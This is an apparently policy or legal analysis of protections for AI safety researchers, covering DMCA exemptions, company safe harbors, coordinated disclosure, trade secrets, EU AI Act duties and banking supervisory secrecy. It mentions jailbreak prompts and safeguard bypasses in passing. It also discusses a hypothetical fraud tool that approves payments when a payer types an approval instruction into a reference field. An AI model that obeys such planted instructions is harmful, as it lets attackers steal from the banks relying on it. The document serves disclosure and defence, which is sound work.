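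Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested another for research on bias in generative AI models, and HackerOne and two policy groups asked the Office to include other harmful outputs. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office must consult, said that copyright law should not hinder the research. Opponents included an app industry association and licensors of DVD and Blu-ray encryption. The licensors objected that the exemption could cover disc players containing AI, and argued that contracts, not technical locks, were blocking the researchers.

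The Register largely accepted the point about contracts. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register praised the research and thought it probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended denying the exemption. The researchers' difficulties came from companies controlling access to their own online services, and an exemption would not stop those companies from closing accounts. The research also probably didn't involve the kind of circumvention that section 1201 forbids. The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the decision was not a judgment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security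 Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Researchers did not get the exemption, but if a company sues one over a cleverly worded prompt, the researcher can point out that the Copyright Office doubts section 1201 applies. A court does not have to agree. The Office had little evidence about what users gain access to when they evade a filter, and it considered only online services, not AI built into a device.

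The current round of exemption rulemaking will not change researchers' legal position soon. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and replies run until March 2027. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, which needs a fuller review, so the security exemption should survive. Renewals take effect in October 2027. A July 2026 post in Techdirt's *dmca 1201* archive reports that a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit over the scraping of its search results, though Google may refile. The ruling offers AI researchers only modest reassurance, because scraping search results is different from testing a model.

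### The two proposed safe harbors

Companies can remove much of this risk without waiting for Congress, because they write the terms and would bring most of the lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two sets of promises.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. The promise would cover any behaviour that the usage policy forbids, not only security flaws. It could not protect anyone from prosecution, which matters most for tests that might produce illegal images.

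A company that has promised not to sue can still close a researcher's account, so the technical safe harbor deals with suspensions. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, would reinstate any that it suspended wrongly, and would not restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by them, or that the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. The pharmacist would probably prefer the appeal, since few people who find a fault by accident have applied for research status beforehand.

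In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Longpre and colleagues consider giving up that power the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. The company would be judging someone who had just found fault with its product, and it could decide after seeing how embarrassing the finding was. A researcher planning a test could not know whether the protection would hold. Under the proposal, a researcher whom the company accused of bad faith could defend their conduct in court by showing that they had followed the published rules.

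### Who has adopted such terms

Lawmakers have mostly left these promises to companies. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research. Ten state bills on advanced AI also give no special protection to researchers who use AI to look for security flaws, according to Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026).

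Safe harbors for conventional security research are common, and IBM (2025) and GitHub both publish one. In 2024, OpenAI responded to a draft of the safe harbor paper by extending its protections to some model safety research. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. The last column of the table shows an estimate of whether each set of terms would protect the pharmacist's test if the maker of the clinic product had adopted them.

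| Terms | Testing covered | Main condition or promise | Would the dose test qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" | The tester must avoid harming individuals, the public or IBM | Probably not |
| GitHub | Security research that follows its policy | GitHub considers the research "authorized" under the CFAA and DMCA | Probably not |
| Anthropic, as quoted by CyberScoop | Testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability | The tester may do only what is "minimally required" to prove it | Probably not |
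| OpenAI, as Longpre and colleagues described it in 2024 | Security research, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | The scope remained somewhat ambiguous | Perhaps, if the pharmacist counts as an academic |
| HackerOne's AI text | Unintended outputs, safety bypasses and other model behaviour | The adopter refrains from legal action and relaxes some terms of service | Yes, if the adopter has listed the product |

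HackerOne's version comes closest to the legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Its *Safe Harbor* guidance says that a company should not decide unilaterally whether research was in good faith and may not remove protection retroactively. It says that if the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. But it names no arbitrator, so a serious dispute could still end up in court. The guidance also doesn't promise that researchers' accounts will stay open.

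Few companies may have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne turns on its security safe harbor by default for new customers, but each customer must choose to add the AI version. The launch announcement for the AI version named Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and other well-known customers but did not identify any company that had adopted it. It covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If the model's developer adopted it and the maker of the clinic product did not, the pharmacist would have permission to test the model but not the assistant that nurses use.

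The largest developers have preferred to choose their testers. OpenAI invites outsiders to report security flaws for rewards through its bug bounty programme. For broader testing, it runs a network of vetted researchers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Such programmes can impose the confidentiality obligations that uninvited testers avoid. When OpenAI offered a reward in 2025 for defeating the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, it required accepted testers to sign an NDA covering their prompts and findings.

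### When several models share a flaw

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw about it before publishing on an agreed schedule. The researcher usually waits 90 days under the rules that Longpre and colleagues borrow from computer security. This is fairly simple with one developer but gets harder if, for example, a pharmacist tries the same nursing note on three developers' models and gets a dangerous dose from all of them.

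The pharmacist should first repeat the test enough times to rule out a fluke. She or he should then send the report to each developer, and to the maker of any product known to have the fault, on the same day and with the same proposed publication date. If one developer heard weeks before the others, its public repair could reveal the flaw while the other models still had it. The pharmacist can't rely on the first developer to alert the others, since the FLARE-AI study found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors.

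Someone without the time or contacts can ask a coordinator for help. The best-known one for software is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It contacts the affected companies, collects their responses and normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not they have fixed the flaw. In April 2025 it published a note on two prompting methods that bypassed the safeguards of chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. However, the center can't order a developer to cooperate, and it might decline a report about a wrong dose because its work is computer security, in which case the pharmacist would have to coordinate with the companies.

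A company's rules for reporting flaws in its own systems can make it harder for researchers to warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic's policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party without "notice" from the company, and a rival developer is a third party. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing", so it would probably agree to a joint schedule, but a tester relying on its policy should settle this with the company before contacting anyone else.

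Once the developers have a repair, they need to tell the companies that build on their models, and those companies need to tell the clinics. The pharmacist can publish the full report when all three models are fixed or when the agreed period ends, whichever comes first. Clinics should still get a plain warning within days, even if the exact wording stays private for longer. The 90-day delay mainly keeps attackers from using a flaw before it is repaired, but a wrong dose is of little use to an attacker and can hurt a child without anyone meaning harm. Secrecy protects far more people when a prompt extracts instructions for a weapon, and it may never be safe to publish those details.

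### Could attackers use a safe harbor?

Longpre and colleagues argue that when a company promises not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts, the protection depends on what someone did, which a court or the company can examine afterwards. A company might fear that criminals will call themselves researchers, but anyone who stole data, harmed users or ignored the disclosure rules would have no protection. Strict terms of service are also less likely to deter malicious users than researchers, so they can discourage people from reporting flaws while doing little to prevent exploitation.

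This argument is convincing for the legal safe harbor, because an attacker gains almost nothing from a promise that applies only to people who report what they find, and the company can still sue everyone else. It is weaker for the technical safe harbor. If a company relaxes its controls on an account, the user could obtain dangerous biological instructions and disappear, and a later finding of bad faith would not undo the damage. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell researchers from attackers, so they suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance.

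Vetting favours people with the right connections and could exclude the pharmacist. A sensible compromise would be to require it only for tests that might produce seriously dangerous material. For tests that look for errors such as a wrong dose, the company could leave its ordinary controls in place and promise a prompt appeal if those controls lock out someone trying to report a problem.

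## Trade secrets and what developers must tell their customers

An NDA binds only the people who sign it. If an evaluator breaks an NDA by telling a clinic about the dangerous dose, the clinic has broken no promise, but trade secret law may still stop it from passing the warning on. In the United States, people can be liable for disclosing a trade secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came through someone who owed its owner a duty of secrecy. Whether people who receive a leaked warning can lawfully share it therefore depends partly on whether the finding is a trade secret. Trade secret status also partly determines how much a developer may leave out of the safety documents that California and the EU now require.

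### What counts as a trade secret

*§1839. Definitions* (United States Code, 2021) defines "trade secret" for the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets owners sue in federal court. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) contains the EU's definition. Both definitions have three elements.

| Element | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it |
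| Value | The information has actual or potential economic value because others lack it | The information has commercial value because it is secret |
| Precautions | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret |

Until 2016, the American definition of a trade secret depended on what "the public" knew. It now depends on what people who could profit from the information know, so a technique that every AI company uses is not a trade secret, even if the public has never heard of it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, begins with whether the information is "actually secret". A developer therefore has to show that its information is secret, even if it stamps every page "confidential".

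The two definitions could diverge on whether safety findings have value. The American one depends on what someone else could gain from the information. A recital to the directive, which is explanatory text that guides courts, gives a broader example: information has commercial value if its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests. A developer could argue that an embarrassing test result qualifies because publication would drive customers away. But the same recital requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a wish to keep selling a faulty product is unlikely to count as one.

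Neither law gives the owner a monopoly on the information. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful in the United States. The European Union's directive also lets people learn a secret by testing a publicly available product, unless a valid contract forbids it. The pharmacist who got a wrong dose from a public chatbot has therefore not stolen anything. European courts must also dismiss a claim against someone who disclosed a secret to protect a legitimate interest recognised by law, or who revealed wrongdoing to protect the public. A European clinic that passed on a leaked warning to protect children would have a reasonable defence. An American clinic would have a weaker one, because the federal immunity for whistleblowers does not cover warnings to other clinics.

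### Four safety findings

A benchmark score is a model's result on a standard test. Once a model is on sale, any rival can run a public test on it, so the score is hardly a secret. An unreleased model's score has a much stronger claim to trade secret protection, because rivals could learn from it what is possible and how far behind they are. Hattingh (2025) argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret.

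A jailbreak prompt, which is wording that gets a model past its safeguards, is usually a weak trade secret. Any user might stumble on it, and although it has some value to a rival as a test for its own model, most of the harm from publication would come from misuse. A private collection of thousands of working prompts is a stronger candidate, because the American definition of a trade secret expressly covers compilations and a rival would have to spend heavily to build its own.

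An account of a failed safeguard might say only that the filter misses doses in half-finished nursing notes. A customer can observe that by using the product, and keeping it secret mainly protects the developer's reputation. The developer has a stronger trade secret claim if the account also explains how the filter works and which repairs its engineers tried without success. Hattingh counts knowledge of what does not work among the things an AI company can protect, and such knowledge can save a competitor months of work.

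The last item is a training detail that explains the flaw. Suppose the developer traces the wrong dose to a set of nursing records that gave adult doses without labelling them as such, and to the unusual weight it gave those records in training. If the developer has kept its training recipe secret, this detail is probably a trade secret, because it would help a rival build a better medical model and nobody could readily work it out from the chatbot's answers.

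The developer could tell the clinic which version is affected, what kind of question triggers the fault and that nurses should ignore doses for children, without revealing anything about how it trained the model. A developer can also tell a customer more under an NDA without losing its trade secret, since an NDA is a reasonable precaution. So trade secret law is rarely a good reason for telling a customer nothing, though it may be a good reason for leaving out the cause of the fault.

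### Business secrets and dangerous information

Secrecy that protects a business and secrecy that prevents misuse keep information from different people. A developer can describe its training data to a clinic that has signed an NDA, but would avoid telling a rival. If the developer finds a prompt that extracts instructions for making a nerve agent, however, a rival's safety team may be the most useful recipient, because the rival's model may have the same weakness. Publishing that prompt would be dangerous even if the developer had no business interests to protect.

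The two kinds of secrecy also last for different lengths of time. A training method loses its commercial value as competitors catch up, while the nerve agent instructions stay dangerous even after the developer withdraws the model. If a company cites "sensitivity" without saying which kind it means, others cannot judge who could safely see the information. Some information is sensitive in both ways, possibly including the passages Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

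### The case against redaction rights

Hattingh examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois that would make AI developers publish their protocols for managing catastrophic risks. All four let developers redact trade secrets, and Hattingh argued that this could defeat the purpose of publishing the protocols.

The argument is that the definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover the procedures for testing severe risks that the bills asked developers to describe. Hattingh imagines a new and very efficient safety test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer might redact the whole procedure and still comply fully, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. Developers can also redact information that is only arguably a trade secret. Courts often settle that question only after a dispute, and the bills contained no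 procedure for raising one, so a company that wanted to hide something for other reasons could call it a trade secret at little risk.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. This includes trade secrets, though a company's claim depends largely on whether it reasonably expected secrecy when it invested. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy would be a taking, but publishing data submitted after the law had withdrawn that promise would not. In 2002, a federal appeals court protected Philip Morris's cigarette ingredients even without an explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. Hattingh feared that unconditional redaction rights would give AI companies the same expectation of secrecy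 and make stricter laws harder to pass later.

Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would bar developers from redacting trade secrets that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, though developers could still redact information for public safety or national security. The second would require developers to send their redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials contest secrecy claims and let the public petition them to do so.

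### How redaction works under SB 53

California's governor signed the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) two weeks after Hattingh's article appeared. The law requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

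A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The redaction provision has no public-interest exception and no procedure for reviewing or contesting a redaction.

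The Act leaves some room for enforcement. Redactions must be "necessary", so a developer's opinion alone shouldn't be enough to justify one, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that redacted a bad result and published the good ones could be breaking the law. The five-year retention rule preserves the evidence. But someone first has to suspect that a redaction is improper, and the only clue may be a sentence the developer wrote to justify it.

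Developers can also avoid having to mark or justify redactions, because SB 53 asks for summaries and a company can leave an awkward detail out. This supports what is probably the best reply to Hattingh, that developers will write vaguer documents if the law exposes the secrets they write down. The public may then learn less than it does from a detailed document with some passages missing. Hattingh concedes that developers would keep considerable freedom to decide what goes into their protocols. Publication also destroys a trade secret permanently, whereas officials or evaluators could check the full text in confidence.

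The reply is a good argument against the public-interest exception but hardly addresses the proposal for review. An attorney general could read the redacted passages in confidence without destroying any trade secret, and developers would have less reason to overclaim if they expected someone to look. Review would work even better if the law set a minimum level of detail for the summaries. The constitutional worry seems less urgent than Hattingh suggests. *Monsanto* implies that California could change the rule for future documents by giving clear notice, although under the Philip Morris decision that becomes less certain the longer the present rule lasts.

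Trade secrets also limit what California officials share about serious incidents. Officials must "strongly consider" trade secret risks before sending an incident report to other parts of government, and must leave trade secrets out of their annual summary, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

None of this would help the maker of the clinic product, because SB 53's risk summaries cover only catastrophic risks. The report that accompanies a new model must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The firm might read there that the developer advises against relying on the model for medical decisions, but it would not learn about the nursing note.

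### What the EU requires developers to tell customers

The EU AI Act is more directly relevant because it regulates what companies in the supply chain tell one another. The limits on this disclosure come from the AI Act itself, since the trade secrets directive treats disclosures required by other laws as lawful. The directive's opening article, *Subject matter and scope*, also leaves intact any law that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or the authorities for reasons of public interest.

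Three of its duties matter here. One covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The other two cover high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment, or if it is a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, or helps keep such a product safe.

| Duty | Who must inform whom | What they must share about flaws | Protection for trade secrets | Applies from |
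|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | The developer of a general-purpose model informs companies that intend to build it into an AI system | Enough for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations | In the same provision | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 25(2) | The original provider of an AI system informs whoever turns it into a high-risk system | "Known limitations and failure modes", where relevant to compliance | In Article 25(5) | 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
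| Article 25(4) | A supplier, including a model developer, informs the maker of a high-risk system | Whatever their written agreement specifies as necessary for compliance | Only in a recital | The same dates as Article 25(2) |

The duty in *Article 53* is the only one already in force. It began to apply in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before then (European Commission, 2025). Developers must keep the documentation up to date and make it available to downstream providers. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

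*Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of that documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and training data. It does not list test results, known flaws or past incidents. The full technical documentation does include evaluation results, but Article 53 requires developers to give it only to authorities that ask for it, and those authorities have secrecy duties. The choice of items is odd from a safety point of view, because a clinic software company could manage without the architecture and parameter count, which some developers guard closely, but would immediately benefit from a list of known failures.

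The wording in *Article 25* about "known limitations and failure modes" is much better, but it is new and narrow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added it in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The duty applies when, for example, a hospital takes a general chatbot and gives it a new, high-risk purpose. The chatbot's provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. A provider can do that with one sentence in its terms, and its lawyers will probably advise it to.

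Makers of high-risk systems will depend more on Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with each supplier. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty and of Article 25(2) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But the Act leaves the parties to work out what information is necessary. The protection for trade secrets is also unclear. Article 25(5) protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, while Recital 88 says suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets". The numbering may be a drafting mistake, since paragraph 3 contains no duty to share information with anyone. Suppliers will cite the recital, but their customers have the better argument because the article is the binding text. Even so, few small companies would want to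 test that argument in court against their main supplier.

Schnurr (2026) warned in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that suppliers might stop serving makers of high-risk systems if the duties seem uncertain or excessive, and that this would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes the paper. The concern is plausible for a small supplier of software tools or data, but less convincing for a large model developer, which must prepare documentation for downstream providers anyway and can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

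Schnurr also noted that companies often use a model through a cloud host, so they may have a contract with the host but not with the developer. The host can sign the agreement that Article 25(4) requires, but it can't describe a flaw that the developer hasn't told it about.

### Would the maker of the clinic product find out?

Suppose the clinic product is on sale in the EU and the evaluator has reported the dangerous dose to the model's developer. Article 53 already applies, so the maker of the clinic product can ask for the current documentation. It has a good argument that a repeatable dosing error is a limitation it needs to understand. The developer may answer that its documentation already warns of inaccurate medical information and that Annex XII requires no more. But a warning that general would apply to any language model, and it gives the maker of the clinic product no reason to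 block dose answers now.

Article 53 requires the developer to update its documentation but sets no deadline for adding a newly discovered flaw and does not clearly require the developer to alert existing customers. A firm that read the documentation when it chose the model might never open it again. The firm can complain to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if it believes the developer has broken the rules, but it must first suspect that something is missing.

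Article 25(4) could eventually help. If the assistant is meant to advise on doses, it is probably a medical device and a high-risk system, so the duty would apply from August 2028. If it only tidies up nurses' notes, it may be neither. A product already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product law, including medical device law, protects people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. Article 25 is one of the provisions it may limit.

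The firm therefore probably won't learn of the nursing note from any document that the law now requires. The main reason is that no rule clearly obliges the developer to warn its customers about a specific fault when it discovers one. Trade secret law is a smaller obstacle, since the wording of the note and the model's wrong answer have little claim to protection.

The firm can try to get that obligation by contract, without waiting for 2028. The developer would promise to report, within a few days, any confirmed fault that could injure someone. The report would name the affected versions and the kind of input that triggers the fault, but the developer could keep the training details to itself. If the firm buys access through a cloud host, the host would need the same promise from the developer. The contract should also let the firm pass the warning on to its clinics, because an NDA could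 otherwise prevent this.

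## Supervisory confidentiality and government testers

The developer may never tell the maker of the clinic product about the nursing note, yet a government official might already know about it. Regulators inspect companies, and government laboratories test models. Both see evidence that customers can't get, and both keep much of it secret. The most developed secrecy rules come from American banking. They apply to whatever an examiner finds at a bank, including a faulty AI tool, although nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

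### What banking secrecy covers

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Information they learn or produce when examining a firm is confidential supervisory information, which the firm may not freely share. The Federal Reserve's definition, in the eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), covers examination reports, supervisory letters and any information "derived from or related to" them. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.) Any part of a document that would reveal an examiner's conclusion is also confidential, even if the document is the bank's own memo.

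Confidential supervisory information belongs to the agency, even when the bank has the document in its files. Under the OCC's current rules in the eCFR, anyone who discloses it without permission may face the criminal penalties for stealing government property.

The Federal Reserve's confidentiality rules exclude documents that a bank prepared for its own business purposes and still holds, as long as they contain no supervisory information. An examiner's copy of such a document becomes confidential, but the bank's original does not. So if the bank's staff notice a fault in an AI tool and record it before the examiner arrives, the bank can share the finding with anyone its supplier contract allows. If the examiner finds the fault first, the bank needs permission under those rules for each disclosure.

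The FDIC's current rules, also in the eCFR, are the strictest of the three. They require written authorisation for almost any disclosure outside the bank.

| Who wants to see the finding | Federal Reserve | OCC | FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's lawyer or auditor | Yes, when their work calls for it | Yes, when there is a business reason | Only with prior approval |
| The supplier of the AI tool | Yes, if its service requires it and it signs a confidentiality agreement | Only if it counts as a consultant under contract and signs an agreement | Only with prior approval |
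| An unrelated bank that uses the tool | Only with permission from the general counsel | Only with prior approval | Only with prior approval |

Anyone asking for the Federal Reserve's permission must show a "substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality. The OCC normally allows itself 60 days to answer a complete request, which is a long wait for a warning about software.

### One faulty tool at forty-one banks

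Suppose forty-one banks use the same AI tool to check payments for fraud. At one of them, an examiner finds that the tool approves a suspicious payment if the payer types an instruction to approve it into the reference field. The examiner describes the fault in a letter to that bank. The other forty banks don't know about it, and a thief who learned of it could steal from any of them.

The first bank can switch the tool off. If the Federal Reserve supervises it, the bank can also show the letter to the supplier under a confidentiality agreement, as long as it keeps a record of the disclosure. The supplier may use the information only as its contract with that bank allows. It could fix the software, and the update would presumably reach every customer. But it couldn't tell the other forty what the examiner found, so they wouldn't know to recheck payments the tool had already approved. The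 supplier would also need the Federal Reserve's permission to show the letter to the developer of the underlying model, even if only the developer could fix the fault.

The regulator has much more freedom to share information than the bank. The OCC may give supervisory information to other banks whenever the Comptroller considers it necessary or appropriate, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have similar discretion. The secrecy rules therefore prohibit the bank from warning the other forty, but they allow the regulator to do so without requiring it. The agencies have made firmer commitments about their own leaks. In a joint announcement with the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the FDIC promised to notify affected banks within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of supervisory information, unless the law prevents it. None of the three sets of rules sets a similar deadline for telling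 banks that a tool they use is faulty.

In August 2026, the OCC published a draft rule that would help by letting anyone holding supervisory information disclose an "anonymized anecdote" that doesn't reveal the affairs of any person (OCC, 2026). Since the draft counts a company as a person, the first bank probably couldn't name the tool or its supplier. It could still tell other bankers at a meeting that a payment tool had obeyed an instruction in a reference field. That would be enough detail for them to test their own tools, but also enough for a thief in the audience to try the same attack.

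A private call would be safer, and the OCC is considering an exception that might allow one. Under it, a bank could share supervisory information with another bank for purposes such as improving practice. The recipient might have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the first bank might have to send the OCC a copy of what it shared within 15 days. The OCC worries that banks would press one another for information, making them all less open with examiners. An exception limited to faults in shared products would reduce that risk because it wouldn't expose a bank's ratings or finances.

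The OCC's draft would benefit suppliers more clearly. A bank could show findings to a wider range of service providers without asking first, if they are incorporated in the United States, have a business need and accept the OCC's authority over their work. But providers still couldn't pass the findings on to their own suppliers without approval. This would exclude an AI model's developer unless the bank also has a contract with the developer.

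### When examiners inspect the supplier

The forty banks have a better chance of hearing about the fault if examiners inspect the supplier itself. The Bank Service Company Act lets the banking agencies examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The agencies coordinate this work through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). According to FFIEC's *Supervision of Technology Service Providers*, the regulator of credit unions has no independent authority over these suppliers, so a credit union that uses the same tool depends on other agencies to inspect the supplier.

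The agencies can find out which banks use a supplier. Banks notify the FDIC of their contracts for services that the Act covers (FDIC, 2024). Examiners also ask suppliers for customer lists, which they use to identify the banks entitled to a report, according to Community Banking Connections' *Managing Service Provider Relationships and Risks*. But they don't inspect every supplier. FFIEC's *Administrative Guidelines* (2012) tell examiners to rank suppliers by the risk they pose to client banks and to decide how often to examine them on that basis. A young AI company with forty-one customers might rank well below a firm that processes payments for thousands.

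After an examination, the supplier receives the report, and its client banks can receive the report's "Open section". Under the procedure in FFIEC's *ROE Distribution*, from a 2012 handbook, the agencies send that section automatically only if the supplier's overall rating is 4 or 5, the two worst grades. If the rating is better, a bank must request the report from its own regulator and prove that it had a valid contract with the supplier on the examination date. No recipient may pass the report on.

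This procedure suits a supplier that is failing in general, but it works badly when a competent supplier has one dangerous fault. That supplier might well be rated 2 or 3, in which case the forty banks could ask for the report, but nothing would prompt them to ask. A bank that signed its contract a month after the examination couldn't get the report at all, and neither could a bank still deciding whether to buy the tool.

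These limits come more from agency practice than from law. The FDIC's current rules let it give any record about an examined data centre to every insured bank that the centre serves, whatever the centre's rating. Examined suppliers are themselves prohibited from sharing findings with the banks they serve. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026), a proposal from June, would let them do so if there is a business purpose and a confidentiality agreement. Suppliers could still choose not to share, and those with serious faults would have the most to lose by sharing. The proposal would not let suppliers share findings with prospective customers, although the FDIC asked for comments on the idea.

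The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) extended the comment period on its proposal by five weeks to October 5, 2026, which was also the deadline for comments on the OCC's. In *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*, Morrison Foerster expects material differences among the three agencies' rules to remain. A supplier with forty-one client banks may therefore have to find out which agency supervises each one before it can safely send them all the same warning.

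EU law requires regulators to share some findings that they would otherwise have discretion to withhold. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, European authorities designate certain technology suppliers as critical, examine them and issue recommendations. National regulators must then tell the financial firms that use a supplier about the risks identified in those recommendations, even if the firms don't ask, and the firms must take those risks into account. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't follow them. If it doesn't reply or its explanation is inadequate, the authorities generally have to name it publicly. As a last resort, a national regulator can order firms to stop using the service.

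DORA would help the forty banks a great deal if their supplier were big enough to be designated critical, but a specialist in payment fraud probably would not be. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The banks would have to rely on their contracts instead. DORA says these must require suppliers of important services to report developments that could materially affect their ability to provide those services, but the supplier would be the first to judge whether a hidden fault is such a development.

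### Candour, bank runs and the cost of silence

The OCC proposes to relax secrecy but still defends it, arguing that supervision depends on candour. Examiners may soften their criticism if they expect outsiders to read it, and banks may stop volunteering bad news. Disclosure could also drive away customers and investors and lead to a bank run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that even a sound bank can fail. The OCC bases this argument on its supervisory experience rather than measurements, but the danger of runs is familiar enough that the argument deserves weight.

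The agencies also criticize their own rules. The OCC thinks its current framework gives too much priority to confidentiality and makes it harder for banks to manage their operations. It found that the threat of criminal penalties discouraged banks from deciding for themselves what the rules covered, and even from asking for permission to disclose. It wants to delete the reference to these penalties, partly because recent court decisions cast doubt on when prosecutors could seek them. The FDIC reports that it routinely approves many kinds of request, and that requiring approval for them appears to serve no significant purpose.

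Fear of a run is a good reason to hide a bank's rating or expected losses, but a poor reason to hide a fault in a payment tool, because the warning doesn't need to name the bank where the examiner found it. With forty-one banks using the tool, an unnamed one would be hard to identify. If only two used it, each would know which one the examiner had visited, and the worry about candour would be more serious. The remaining danger is that thieves will hear of the fault before the supplier repairs it, which is a reason to warn the other banks privately rather than not at all.

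The OCC's proposal could also help researchers see patterns across banks by letting banks give supervisory information to nonprofit organisations, which could publish it only after combining and anonymising it. One of the OCC's examples is research into emerging risks from novel technologies. Such research could show that payment tools often follow instructions from payers, but a bank needs to know about its own tool long before such a study appears.

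### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act has imposed a duty of confidentiality since August 2025. It binds the European Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect inspections, legal proceedings, classified information, and public and national security.

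Authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk and use their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. This limits the damage from a leak, but it could also make patterns harder to notice. An authority that has deleted one company's test records can't compare them with records of a similar failure at another company two years later.

Article 78 leaves several ways to disclose a safety finding:

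- **Warnings.** The duty of confidentiality does not affect authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders.
- **Protected disclosures.** The protection for trade secrets gives way in the cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public.
- **Criminal law.** People must still provide information when national criminal law requires it.
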